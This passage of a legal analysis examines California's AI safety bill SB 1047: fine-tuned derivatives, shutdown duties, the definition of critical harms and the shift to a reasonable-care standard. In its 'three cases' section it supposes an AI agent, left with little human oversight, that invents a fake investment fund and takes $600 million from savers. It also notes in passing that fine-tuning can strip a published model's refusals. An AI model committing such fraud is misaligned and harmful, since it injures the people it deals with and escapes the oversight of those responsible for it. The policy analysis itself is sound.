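| $20 million | 1.4×10^25 | Derivative | Original developer |
| $50 million | 3.6×10^25 | New covered model | The company that fine-tuned it |

A $1 million fine-tune is too small to create a new covered model. It also doesn't count as a fine-tuned derivative, because that requires spending more than $10 million. So the original developer is responsible when somebody spends $20 million reworking its model but not, under this clause, when somebody spends $1 million or $1,000 removing its safeguards.

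This was most likely a drafting error, since hardly anyone could have wanted it. In June, the definitions of a covered model and a derivative mirrored each other, with the same number of operations in each. In August, the drafters added the same cost condition to both. In the first definition, the condition keeps small fine-tuners from becoming developers, as intended, but in the second it reduces what the original developer is responsible for. To match the supporters' account, the clause on derivatives should have covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations *or* at a cost of no more than $10 million.

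In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz wrote that fine-tunes costing less than $10 million "are the responsibility of the original developer". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a sympathetic guide to the August text, defined a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. By contrast, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* reported that models fine-tuned for less than $10 million were exempt from the bill's requirements. That is close to the literal reading, though the article may have meant only that the people doing the fine-tuning were exempt.

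None of these accounts mentions the mismatch. Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause and quoted the definition of a covered model in full, but moved on to critical harm without quoting the definition of a derivative. The Legislature did not change that definition between the 22 August version and final passage.

Falling prices would have widened the gap. Fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations costs about $42 million on the assumptions above, but it would cost less than $10 million if chips rented for less than 48 cents an hour. Every fine-tune costing more than $10 million would then use more than 3×10^25 operations, so no fine-tuned copy could meet both conditions for a derivative. Mowshowitz presumed that prices would fall this far by January 2027. The agency could have restored the derivative category by raising the operations threshold.

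### Whether other parts of the bill filled the gap

The closest thing to a remedy is the broader term "post-training modification", which includes all fine-tuning, regardless of cost. The developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of such modifications, and address the possibility that someone could use the model to make modifications that might cause or materially enable a critical harm. So before training a covered model, the company had to plan tests for the risks of even a $1 million fine-tune.

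But these are duties to test and to explain. The rule against releasing a dangerous model applied to covered models and their derivatives, and the definition of post-training modification didn't extend the rule to anything else.

The release rule gives a stronger answer, because it also applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the original model would *materially enable* a critical harm, even without causing it. If a stranger needs only $1 million to turn a published model into a tool for making biological weapons, the published model has arguably enabled the attack, whatever the bill calls the altered version. Calvin reasoned similarly that when a bad actor makes a safe model dangerous, the original developer would not be responsible if the bad actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, but could be responsible if access to the developer's model had materially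 helped.

The "other software" clause might also cover many cheap fine-tuned copies, since almost anyone who uses a model runs it inside some other program. But if every running copy counts as combined with other software, the $10 million condition for fine-tuned copies has almost no effect, and a court might reject a reading that makes another clause pointless. The clause also wouldn't cover fine-tuned weights that somebody merely posts online, because they aren't combined with anything.

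The bill also instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. Together, these provisions would probably have stopped a publisher from escaping responsibility for a catastrophe by pointing to the $10 million condition, though the publisher could still have argued the point in court.

The gap could have mattered more for a company's own products. Suppose a developer spends $1 million fine-tuning its covered model for banks, and thieves steal the new weights. The duty to report stolen weights applied to covered models and the derivatives that the developer controlled. Under a literal reading, the bank version might fall into neither category.

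### Shutting down copies that strangers had downloaded

Open-source developers also objected to the requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The AI Alliance, a group of companies and other organisations that promotes open AI development, wrote in an open letter that the bill required a control able to halt a model "and all derivative models". A developer can't do that once a third party has downloaded the model.

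The letter was right about the spring drafts. In May the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which, read literally, included anybody's computer.

The 5 June version narrowed this to computers belonging to the original developer or a computing cluster's operator. It also excluded models supplied under a standard licence that the parties hadn't negotiated individually, which is how companies usually publish open weights.

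The committee's rewrite two weeks later reintroduced some doubt about whether developers were responsible for copies they did not control. Its definition listed the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the condition about control applied only to the derivatives. The committee's staff nevertheless reassured the open-source community that the bill covered only models that developers controlled, and that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". The enrolled text removed this doubt by applying the condition to the covered model as well.

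By August, the AI Alliance's objection was out of date, but Campus Technology still quoted it in an article about that month's amendments. The letter also criticized the "similar performance" test, which had been removed from the bill in June. Lee had already written in July that some criticisms concerned provisions no longer in the bill.

Mowshowitz thought the critics had the rule "backwards" because it favored open models. A company had to be able to switch off every copy of a model if it kept the weights private, but only the copies it still ran if it published them. He considered this a weakness, since nobody could recall a dangerous open model in an emergency.

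As a partial substitute, the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, even if the machines were only running a model. This could have stopped a large operation on rented machines, but not somebody running a downloaded model on their own hardware.

### What open-source developers and academics still objected to

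Wiener told a sceptical audience at Y Combinator in July, "My goal is not to shut down open source." Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who spoke after him, replied that he would struggle to know how to comply. After the August amendments, Wiener said he had made adjustments for "diverse needs, including those of the open source community". The $10 million threshold and the limits on the shutdown duty gave some support to this claim, and the bill reserved a seat on the Board of Frontier Models for the open-source community.

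The critics were not satisfied:

- Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected that developers had to prevent modifications to their models, which would make large open-source models hard to build or use in California.
- Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to target specific misuse and not the models themselves.
- Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, listed Clement Delangue among the opponents. He runs Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models.
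- A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2024) called the amendments "more about optics than substance" and said they did little for academics and open-source developers.

Context Fund overstated its case. The duty to prevent unsafe modifications was one of the developer's cybersecurity duties, and it covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. The publisher of an open model didn't have to stop strangers from changing it, but did have to take care that their changes wouldn't lead to a critical harm. That is less demanding, but still difficult when anyone can remove the safeguards.

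The complaint about optics has more merit than the bill's supporters acknowledged. At the prices used above, $10 million buys about 7.2×10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the 3×10^25 threshold already in the bill. An academic or a startup spending less than $10 million therefore had no duties as a developer under the July text either. The amendment added protection only in case computing became much cheaper or the agency lowered the threshold.

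Mowshowitz listed the $10 million floor among the biggest practical changes of August, and it did give small companies a simple way to tell whether the bill applied to them. But it mainly helped people who modify models. Lee was worried about the companies that publish models, and apart from the apparent drafting slip, the floor did not help them.

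## Which harms counted as critical

SB 1047 required the developer responsible for a model to guard only against "critical harms", which excluded almost everything people complained about in the AI products of 2024. Libel by a chatbot, fake nude images and ordinary phone scams were all far less severe than the definition required. The definition was fairly specific about the kinds of disaster it covered but vague about how large they had to be.

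### From dangerous abilities to dangerous outcomes

Until June 2024 the drafts relied mainly on another term, "hazardous capability", which described the model itself. Under the March version, set out in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the test was whether a listed disaster would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model.

To test for this, a developer might ask two groups of volunteers to plan a harmless stand-in for one step of making a weapon, giving one group the model and the other only a search engine, and measure how much better the first group does. Abilities that emerged only after expert fine-tuning also counted, so a developer could not rule out a hazardous capability by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The California Legislature's 5 June draft required the safety protocol to name tests and results that would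 give reasonable assurance that the model would not come close to having a hazardous capability.

Developers who wanted the exemption had to make this judgement before training. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called that a catch-22, since a company has to train a model before it can test it. Senate staff replied that the bill only asked developers to decide whether they could rule out a hazardous capability, and expected that most could not. The requirement was therefore not a true catch-22, because a company that could not rule one out could still train its model under the bill's precautions. But if the staff were right, most developers would not have qualified for the exemption.

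The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* went further and objected that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models, which was an exaggeration for the same reason. Commentary from the Institute for Law & AI defended the early approach, arguing that the danger of publishing potentially harmful models justified precautions that might greatly hinder open-source development.

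A critical harm, by contrast, is an outcome. Early drafts also used this term, but defined it only by pointing back to the list in the definition of "hazardous capability". In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff proposed that the bill stop switching between the terms and refer throughout to the risk that a model would cause or enable a critical harm. A CalMatters transcript shows that Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the June hearing.

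The rewrite changed what a developer had to assess. Suppose a model can explain how to attack a power station, but it runs only on the developer's servers, behind filters that block such requests. Under the March text, the model had a hazardous capability regardless of the filters. The enrolled text told developers to take safeguards into account when testing, so the developer could argue that the filters kept the risk of an attack reasonable. A developer that published its model's weights would have found that harder to argue, because anyone could remove the safeguards.

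SB 1047 still judged models partly by their capabilities. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a database entry on the bill, required developers to assess before release whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The ban on release moved further away from a capability test. In June, it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model *can* cause or enable a critical harm. In the enrolled text, it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model *will* cause or materially enable one, which would be easier for a company with a capable but well-guarded model to dispute.

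### The four kinds of critical harm

| Kind of harm | March version | June committee version | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, in one incident or several related ones | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, if a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it |
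| A model's own conduct | $500 million of damage from autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a human | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from autonomous conduct amounting to a serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from conduct with limited human oversight that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Other | Comparably severe threats | Comparably severe harms | Comparably severe harms |

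The enrolled text counted the creation or use of a weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties" as a critical harm. If police had arrested the makers before anyone was hurt, no critical harm would have happened, though the Attorney General could have cited the episode as evidence that the model posed an unreasonable risk.

The enrolled text of SB 1047 defined "model weight", "fine-tuning" and "person", but not "mass casualties". In ordinary English, casualties include the injured as well as the dead. Emergency services often speak of a mass casualty incident when the number of victims overwhelms local ambulances and hospitals, so the same crash might qualify in a mountain county and not in Los Angeles. A court could have adopted that reading or looked for a fixed number elsewhere in the law. The choice would not matter for an attack that killed thousands of people, but it would determine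 whether one that killed six and put forty in hospital was a critical harm, unless the damage also reached $500 million under another heading. SB 53 later avoided the problem by setting a figure of more than 50 people.

The California Legislature defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". The most natural reading is that a cyberattack on a foreign power grid would count only if losing that grid would have such an effect in California.

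SB 1047 did not define "damage". Suppose an attack blacks out a city for two days. The utility spends $60 million on new equipment, and shops and factories lose $700 million in sales. The attack would fall far short of the bill's damage threshold if only broken property counted, but would pass it if lost sales counted too. A court would also have had to decide what counted as "precise instructions". Working attack code is about as precise as instructions can be. A list of the weak points in a utility's network is useful to an attacker but isn't obviously a set of instructions. Such a list would have been easier to count under the March wording, which did not require precise instructions.

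**A model's own conduct.** The March version of SB 1047 counted any autonomous conduct by a model that would be criminal if a human did it. The final version counted only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which excluded offences that people can commit without any fault. It also covered a model that solicits or helps someone else's crime. "Autonomously" became "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which could include a model that a person checks once a day, but the bill did not specify how much checking would take a model outside the definition.

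**Other grave harms.** The last entry covered other grave harms to "public safety and security" of comparable severity. Applying it would have meant comparing a new disaster with the first three kinds, including the undefined "mass casualties". Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things of the same sort, and the reference to public safety would probably have excluded a purely financial loss, such as a market crash caused by AI systems trading lawfully. An accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory that used a covered model would fit better, because it could be as severe as the listed harms even though it involves no weapon.

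To test how broadly a politician could read the definition, Mowshowitz imagined Newsom, furious about a misleading AI-generated picture, ordering the Attorney General to shut down the model that made it. He wrote that a court might conceivably accept that the picture caused $500 million of damage, but he thought it "a real stretch". That seems right, since the damage would still have to fit one of the four kinds of critical harm.

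### What "materially enable" required, and the three exclusions

In June a harm counted if a model "caused or enabled" it. The August amendments changed this to "caused or materially enabled". The word "materially" was meant to exclude remote contributions, such as an email program's role in a crime, but the bill did not define it. Calvin described the change as leaving the ordinary rules of injury law in place. Three exclusions also removed particular harms from the definition.

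The exclusion for public information replaced the March test, which compared harms against a world without covered models. Assembly committee staff had objected that the old test was too broad, because a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the bill if its creator could have used a knife instead. The example was a little unfair to the draft they were criticising, which counted a model's own crimes only if they caused $500 million of damage, and a stabbing spree would be unlikely to do that. The example applied only after the same committee added mass casualties as a qualifying harm.

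The committee's replacement excluded harms that came from information a model had output, if the information was "otherwise publicly accessible". Staff called it imperfect for two reasons:

- It gave AI developers something like the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post.
- It ignored the possibility that the public information had itself come from another advanced AI.

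The enrolled text of SB 1047 excluded harms from information that was reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or a derivative. Calvin gave the example of a model that pulls together obscure virology papers to help someone make and release a bioweapon. The papers are public, but only a specialist could assemble them, so the attack would be a critical harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described "easily googleable" bioweapon recipes as falling under the exclusion.

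The exclusion still had two gaps. If someone had posted a covered model's answer on a public forum, a court would have had to decide whether the forum was a separate source. A model below the size thresholds was certainly a separate source, so as these smaller models improved, more of the information available from covered models would also have been available from them, and the exclusion would have applied to more harms. A developer could then have said, perhaps truthfully, that its model added nothing to what was already available.

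The second exclusion covered harms caused by a covered model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the other software's ability to cause them. This largely repeats the "materially" requirement in the main definition, but it would have spared a developer from arguing the point again whenever a criminal's program included its model.

The third exclusion concerned the developer's conduct rather than the model. It removed harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled. The *Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask the "but-for" question of whether the criminal would have caused the harm anyway. That question goes wrong when two companies offer equally helpful covered models, because each can say that the criminal would have used the other's.

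The wording was less favorable to developers than this explanation. A model can't help anyone cause harm unless it has been created, so "creation" arguably connects a developer to every harm that its model materially enabled. "Storage" probably covered the theft of weights from badly protected servers. If a court had read these words literally, the third exclusion would have applied to very few harms.

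### Could anyone test for $500 million of damage?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, supported the bill but objected to the $500 million threshold. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, it called the threshold "remarkably high" and extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. It wanted the drafters to remove the threshold for cyberattacks and crimes, and to count property damage from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

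The institute was right about the limits of testing. A developer can check whether a model breaks into a practice copy of a utility's network, but testing the model can't show how much damage a real break-in would do, because that depends mostly on the victim. A utility that can switch to manual controls may be disrupted for an afternoon, while one that can't may be disrupted for weeks.

Still, the duty was to avoid unreasonable risk, which doesn't require an exact forecast. A company that found its model could take over the controls of a regional power grid could hardly claim that the damage would stay at $400 million. The dollar threshold mostly served to exclude small harms. Without it, a hack that stopped one pumping station for an hour might have counted, and the bill would have become a general law on AI-assisted crime. A better answer to the institute might have been to use a model's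 measured capabilities to trigger further testing and keep the dollar figure for deciding penalties after an attack.

The Legislature adopted neither of the institute's suggestions, although the June rewrite let mass casualties qualify under the headings for cyberattacks and crimes. The weapons heading still did not cover property damage. If a radioactive device had contaminated a port and caused billions of dollars in damage but injured almost nobody, the harm could have qualified only under "other grave harms".

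The Chamber of Progress made the opposite criticism, telling the committee that the bill made developers write "speculative fiction about imagined threats" with "no basis in reality". Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* adds that developers would have to imagine "every conceivable negative outcome" of anyone's future use of their tools.

The committee replied that this was in direct contrast to public statements by industry leaders and leading academics. It cited a one-sentence statement from 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The committee also quoted Hinton's view that the risks were "very real".

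This is an appeal to authority, but it has some force because some of the authorities ran companies that the bill would have regulated. It shows that legislators hadn't made up the fear, but not how likely the harms were or whether anyone could test for them. Staff had a stronger reply elsewhere in the same analysis, where they listed the promises that seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made to the White House in July 2023. The companies had agreed to test their systems before release, partly to guard against biological and cyber risks, which makes it hard to dismiss those dangers as fictional.

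The complaint about "every conceivable" outcome was weaker. Developers had to consider four kinds of very large harm, and only the last was open-ended. Other critics thought the bill was too narrow. According to SC Magazine's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*, members of Congress who wrote to Newsom on 15 August objected that it concentrated on hypothetical mass-casualty events and neglected demonstrable problems such as misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. That describes the bill's priorities fairly, but it is an objection only if one law has to deal with everything, and California could legislate on deepfakes separately.

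Critics could fairly say that no AI system had yet caused a disaster of this size. Developers therefore had no past cases to check their tests against, and a court reviewing their choices would have had none either.

### Three cases

If a covered model explains the general biology of a disease much as a university textbook would, and someone who read the explanation later takes part in an attack that causes mass casualties, the first exclusion applies because an ordinary person could have found the same information in a textbook.

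The case is harder if the model tutors the reader for six months, correcting mistakes and answering questions. A developer would say that "information" means the facts, which were all in the library. The Attorney General would say that it means what the model told this person, including advice that was not in the library. Calvin's virology example favours the Attorney General, but it depended on the papers being obscure, and textbooks are not. The March wording would have handled this case better, because the only test was whether the attack would have been significantly harder without the model.

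The second exclusion covers harm done by other software to which a covered model made only a minor contribution. If criminals wrote a program to attack a water system and used a covered model to translate its menus, the attack would work equally well without the translation, so the harm would not count as critical. If the model had instead chosen the targets and found the flaws in their software, it would have contributed materially and the exclusion would not apply.

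Suppose the model translated the fake emails that tricked an employee into giving up a password. The attack depended on those emails, but many ordinary translation tools could have translated them. A court would have had to decide whether the model's contribution was material.

**An agent that commits a $600 million fraud.** Someone gives an AI agent, a program that uses a covered model to plan and carry out tasks by itself, the job of making money and then pays little attention to it. The agent invents a fake investment fund and takes $600 million from savers. Fraud is a crime that requires intent, the victims have lost property, and the human oversight was limited, so this looks like the third kind of critical harm. A developer's lawyers would have had at least three arguments against that:

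- The line is $500 million of "damage", and the same clause lists property damage and property loss separately, so stolen money may be a loss and not damage. Against this, the 5 June draft expressly mentioned theft, and there would be little point in listing property loss if it could never count towards the total.
- The fraud may consist of 60,000 separate thefts of $10,000. The enrolled text referred to a "series" of cyberattacks but had no matching word for a model's own conduct.
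- A fraud needs an intention to deceive, and it is unclear whether a program has intentions. The June drafts told courts to imagine a human with the required state of mind. The enrolled text dropped that phrase and asked only whether the conduct would be a crime "if committed by a human".

None of the three arguments seems strong enough to win, given that the bill told courts to read it liberally, but each could have taken up much of a trial. The June committee version would probably have avoided these disputes, because California law does not normally class fraud as a serious or violent felony, and in that respect the final definition was broader.

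Even then, the developer would not automatically have been liable, since the bill required companies to take precautions but not to insure against every critical harm. The $500 million threshold was also to rise with inflation from 2026. At 3 percent a year, it would have passed $600 million in 2032.

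## What developers had to do to show reasonable care

Under SB 1047, a developer's liability for a disaster involving its model depended on the precautions it had taken. Lawmakers changed the required standard twice during 2024. The spring drafts exempted a developer from most duties if it could certify that its model was safe. The June drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of a critical harm. The enrolled text required reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law.

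| Drafts | Standard | What a developer needed in its files |
|---|---|---|
| March to May | Positive safety determination, later called the limited duty exemption | Grounds for ruling out a hazardous capability, or else proof that it had met the full set of duties |
| June and July | Reasonable assurance | A protocol and test results that justified confidence in the model's safety |
| Enrolled text | Reasonable care | Evidence that it had behaved as a reasonable developer would |

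The Attorney General would have had to prove a violation under any of these versions, as plaintiffs normally do. The drafts also banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", though in spring the ban applied only to models without a certificate.

### Certifying that a model was safe

The March draft set a demanding test, which lawmakers kept almost unchanged in the 8 April text. A developer could make a positive safety determination only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer also had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and account for anything other people might do to the model after training.

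A developer could reach the determination in two ways:

- **By comparison, before training.** The developer had to expect its model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a harmless model, and to have no greater general capability. The harmless model could be one below the size thresholds that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or a covered model with a certificate of its own.
- **By testing, after training.** The developer ran the capability tests in its safety protocol and certified the result.

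The comparison suited companies slightly behind the leaders, since one company's certificate could support another's. But a mistake in the first certificate could spread to every company that relied on it.

A developer that certified its model before training did so under penalty of perjury. The California Legislature's 16 April text extended that penalty to certificates based on testing and to the annual compliance reports that the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. The same draft made the determination optional.

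CalChamber complained that developers could face criminal liability. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, replied that opponents had misrepresented the meaning of perjury and how confident developers had to be. Perjury in California requires a wilful false statement, so an engineer who tested carefully but reached a wrong conclusion would not have committed perjury. The bill also treated a developer as compliant if it made a good-faith error before training, reported the error within 30 days of finishing training, and stopped running the model until the developer met the other duties.

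The opponents still had a point about careless executives. California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker doesn't know to be true the same as one the speaker knows to be false. An officer who signed an unqualified assurance about a model without looking at the evidence might have faced prosecution, though that is arguably a good reason to have the rule.

### Was the determination a catch-22?

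As the Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out, the March text required a developer only to "determine whether it can make" the determination that would certify a model, and a developer that couldn't make it could still train the model under the bill's precautions. The coalition overlooked this when it argued that the text made frontier models impossible to train because developers had to certify a model before training it but could not test it until afterwards. It also overlooked that a developer could compare a new model with a harmless one without testing the new one.

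But the committee's answer somewhat understated the difficulty. The same draft prohibited a developer without a certificate from starting to train a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that somebody, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The developer therefore still had to judge how dangerous the model would be before it existed. That is easier than proving the model harmless, since a developer can restrict access to a dangerous model. The enrolled text banned use and release at an unreasonable risk but left out the ban on training.

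### Too much "reasonable" and too much guidance

Committee staff worried instead that the bill relied on reasonableness too often. They accepted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, but thought that "its appearance in so many of the definitions" made the bill hard to interpret.

The spring drafts of SB 1047 applied the idea of reasonableness to several different requirements. A developer had to "reasonably exclude" a danger, leave a "reasonable margin for safety", obtain "reasonable assurance" from its protocol, put "reasonable safeguards" in place and avoid an "unreasonable risk". Courts have long experience of judging whether a person behaved reasonably, but much less of judging whether a margin for error in a biology test was reasonable.

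The duty to follow "covered guidance" made this worse. Developers had to incorporate all of it when deciding whether they could certify a model, and to implement all of it if they couldn't. The term included:

- guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from California's planned Frontier Model Division;
- industry best practices, including the precautions of companies with comparable models;
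- practices that experts in universities and nonprofits generally recognised;
- standards from standard-setting organisations.

Read literally, this could have turned one company's precaution into a legal duty for its competitors. If one developer tested its models for three months and another used a different method that took six, a third might have had to do both. The coalition objected that nobody knew which practices or organisations would qualify, and wanted California to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute finished its work.

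Wiener told the committee he had left the definition open on purpose because nobody could yet specify all the right guidelines or name the bodies that would write them. Staff called the language "arguably overly vague" and wanted concrete benchmarks that developers could follow and prosecutors could enforce.

Lawmakers solved the problem mostly by weakening the requirement. The 16 April text cut academic practices and standard-setters from the list and limited the rest to guidance relevant to hazardous capabilities. In June, Wiener accepted the Assembly privacy committee's removal of covered guidance altogether, according to a CalMatters transcript of the hearing. The enrolled text required developers only to "consider" best practices and guidance from federal and state agencies and reputable standard-setters. This was much easier to comply with, but it didn't provide the benchmarks Senate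 staff had wanted.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

After the privacy committee deleted the exemption, reasonable assurance became the main standard for a developer's safety protocol. According to the California Legislature's June analysis, the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. It also had to identify specific tests sufficient to provide that assurance.

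Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty, and the 5 June draft of SB 1047 also did not require full certainty. Business groups still complained that the standards were "incredibly vague, broad, impractical, if not impossible", California Insider reported.

The reasonable assurance standard didn't require certainty, so calling it impossible to meet is too strong. It was difficult because assurance depends on what the evidence shows as well as on how hard the company worked to get it. A company that spent a year testing a model with the best available methods and got ambiguous results would have been careful, but it wouldn't have assurance.

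The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers could not foresee every harm. He defined reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

The change would have mattered less than it sounds for the company with ambiguous results, because a reasonable person who can't tell whether a product will help terrorists kill thousands of people would wait to sell it. It would have most helped developers who had done good work but missed something that nobody could have expected them to find.

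The enrolled text of the California Legislature used the phrase in five of the developer's duties. A developer had to take reasonable care:

- in its protocol, to avoid producing a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk;
- in its testing procedure, to evaluate that risk;
- before training, to take other appropriate measures against it;
- before release, to put appropriate safeguards in place;
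- also before release, to make sure that people could trace a model's actions back to it.

The ban on release, by contrast, applied "if there is an unreasonable risk" and did not mention care. On a strict reading, the Attorney General could have argued that a careful developer broke the law even if it could not have known about the risk. Courts usually judge a risk by what a sensible person could have foreseen, so the argument would probably have failed, but the drafters could have ruled it out with a few words.

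### What reasonable care means in court

California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". To win a negligence case, a victim normally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant failed to meet it, and that the failure caused the victim's loss. A jury usually decides whether the defendant was careful enough.

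The judge Learned Hand offered a well-known way to think about this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Roughly, it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on an extra round of tests, and the attack it worries about would cause $500 million of damage:

| How much the tests reduce the chance of the attack | Expected harm prevented | Negligent to skip them? |
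|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | No |
| 1 in 100 | $5 million | Yes |

If the attack would also kill 1,000 people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, tests that reduced the chance of the attack by 1 in 1,000 would be worth more than $10 million. California judges don't give juries this formula, but it shows why reasonable care is hard to judge. The answer depends on the probability of an attack, and nobody has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to estimate it.

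Supporters could reasonably say that the new standard added little to existing law. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that AI developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care, which can include precautions against misuse. California courts have sometimes held a company responsible for what strangers did. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the reckless driving was foreseeable.

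However, Ramakrishnan and his colleagues found considerable uncertainty about how courts would treat the misuse of AI models, and thought that states might differ widely. SB 1047 would have settled part of that question for California by explicitly requiring developers to guard against other people's misuse of their models. It would also have gone beyond negligence law by letting the state sue before anyone was hurt, and by requiring protocols, test records and audits that a company could otherwise choose not to produce.

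Critics could reply that "reasonable care" means little in an industry without settled practices. A jury can judge a surgeon by what other surgeons do, but in 2024 there was hardly any common practice for testing dangerous capabilities. Andrew Selbst (2020) had already argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that AI strains negligence law because its errors are hard to predict, although he was writing about people who use AI tools. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) worried that a victim would have to identify a precaution the company should have taken, when nobody knows the right precaution for some of the worst risks. He preferred to make developers pay for certain harms however careful they had been.

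Courts can decide what reasonable care requires even when an industry has no established custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies didn't supply them. California juries likewise may consider custom but aren't bound by it. So a developer could not have defended itself just by showing that its competitors tested as little as it did, and it could not have known in advance how much more testing a jury would expect.

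The enrolled text gave some content to the standard by listing four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer followed it;
3. whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of companies with comparably powerful models;
4. how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

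These factors were not entirely new in August, since the spring drafts contained a similar list for the Frontier Model Division to use in drafting model jury instructions. That list also covered whether following the protocol might plausibly have avoided the harm, and it used the state of the art as the standard for a developer's investigation. The enrolled list omitted both points, although they would probably still have mattered under ordinary principles of causation and care.

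Comparing a developer's protocol with those of other companies would have helped create the industry custom that critics said was missing, because SB 1047 would have required developers to publish redacted protocols and each could have seen what the others promised. The comparison would have been less helpful for the company with the most powerful model, which might have had no comparable company to measure itself against. If every company had written a weak protocol, the comparison would have favoured them all.

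Developers only had to consider NIST's guidance, which doesn't appear in the four factors. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) overstated NIST's role by describing reasonable care as a well-established standard that included following NIST's safety standards.

### Anthropic's proposal to wait for harm

Much of the August compromise traces to Anthropic, which trains some of the largest models and which the bill would have covered. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill only if lawmakers made a long list of changes.

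Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a developer before any harm has occurred. Under the July text, the state could seek large penalties from a company whose protocol failed to provide reasonable assurance. Anthropic thought this might work in a mature industry, but argued that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research". It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework much like the protocols in the bill. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might choose the wrong rules.

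Anthropic proposed deterrence instead:

- Developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would not prescribe its contents.
- Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to develop, publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent and catastrophic risk to the public.
- After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practices in a way that materially contributed.

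The company recognised that this would make developers partly responsible for other people's crimes. It accepted that a court should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it. But developers can, in principle, train an AI model to refuse to help with a crime. This distinction works best for models that run on the developer's own servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the refusals away, so the developer's position is closer to the laptop maker's, except that it chose to publish.

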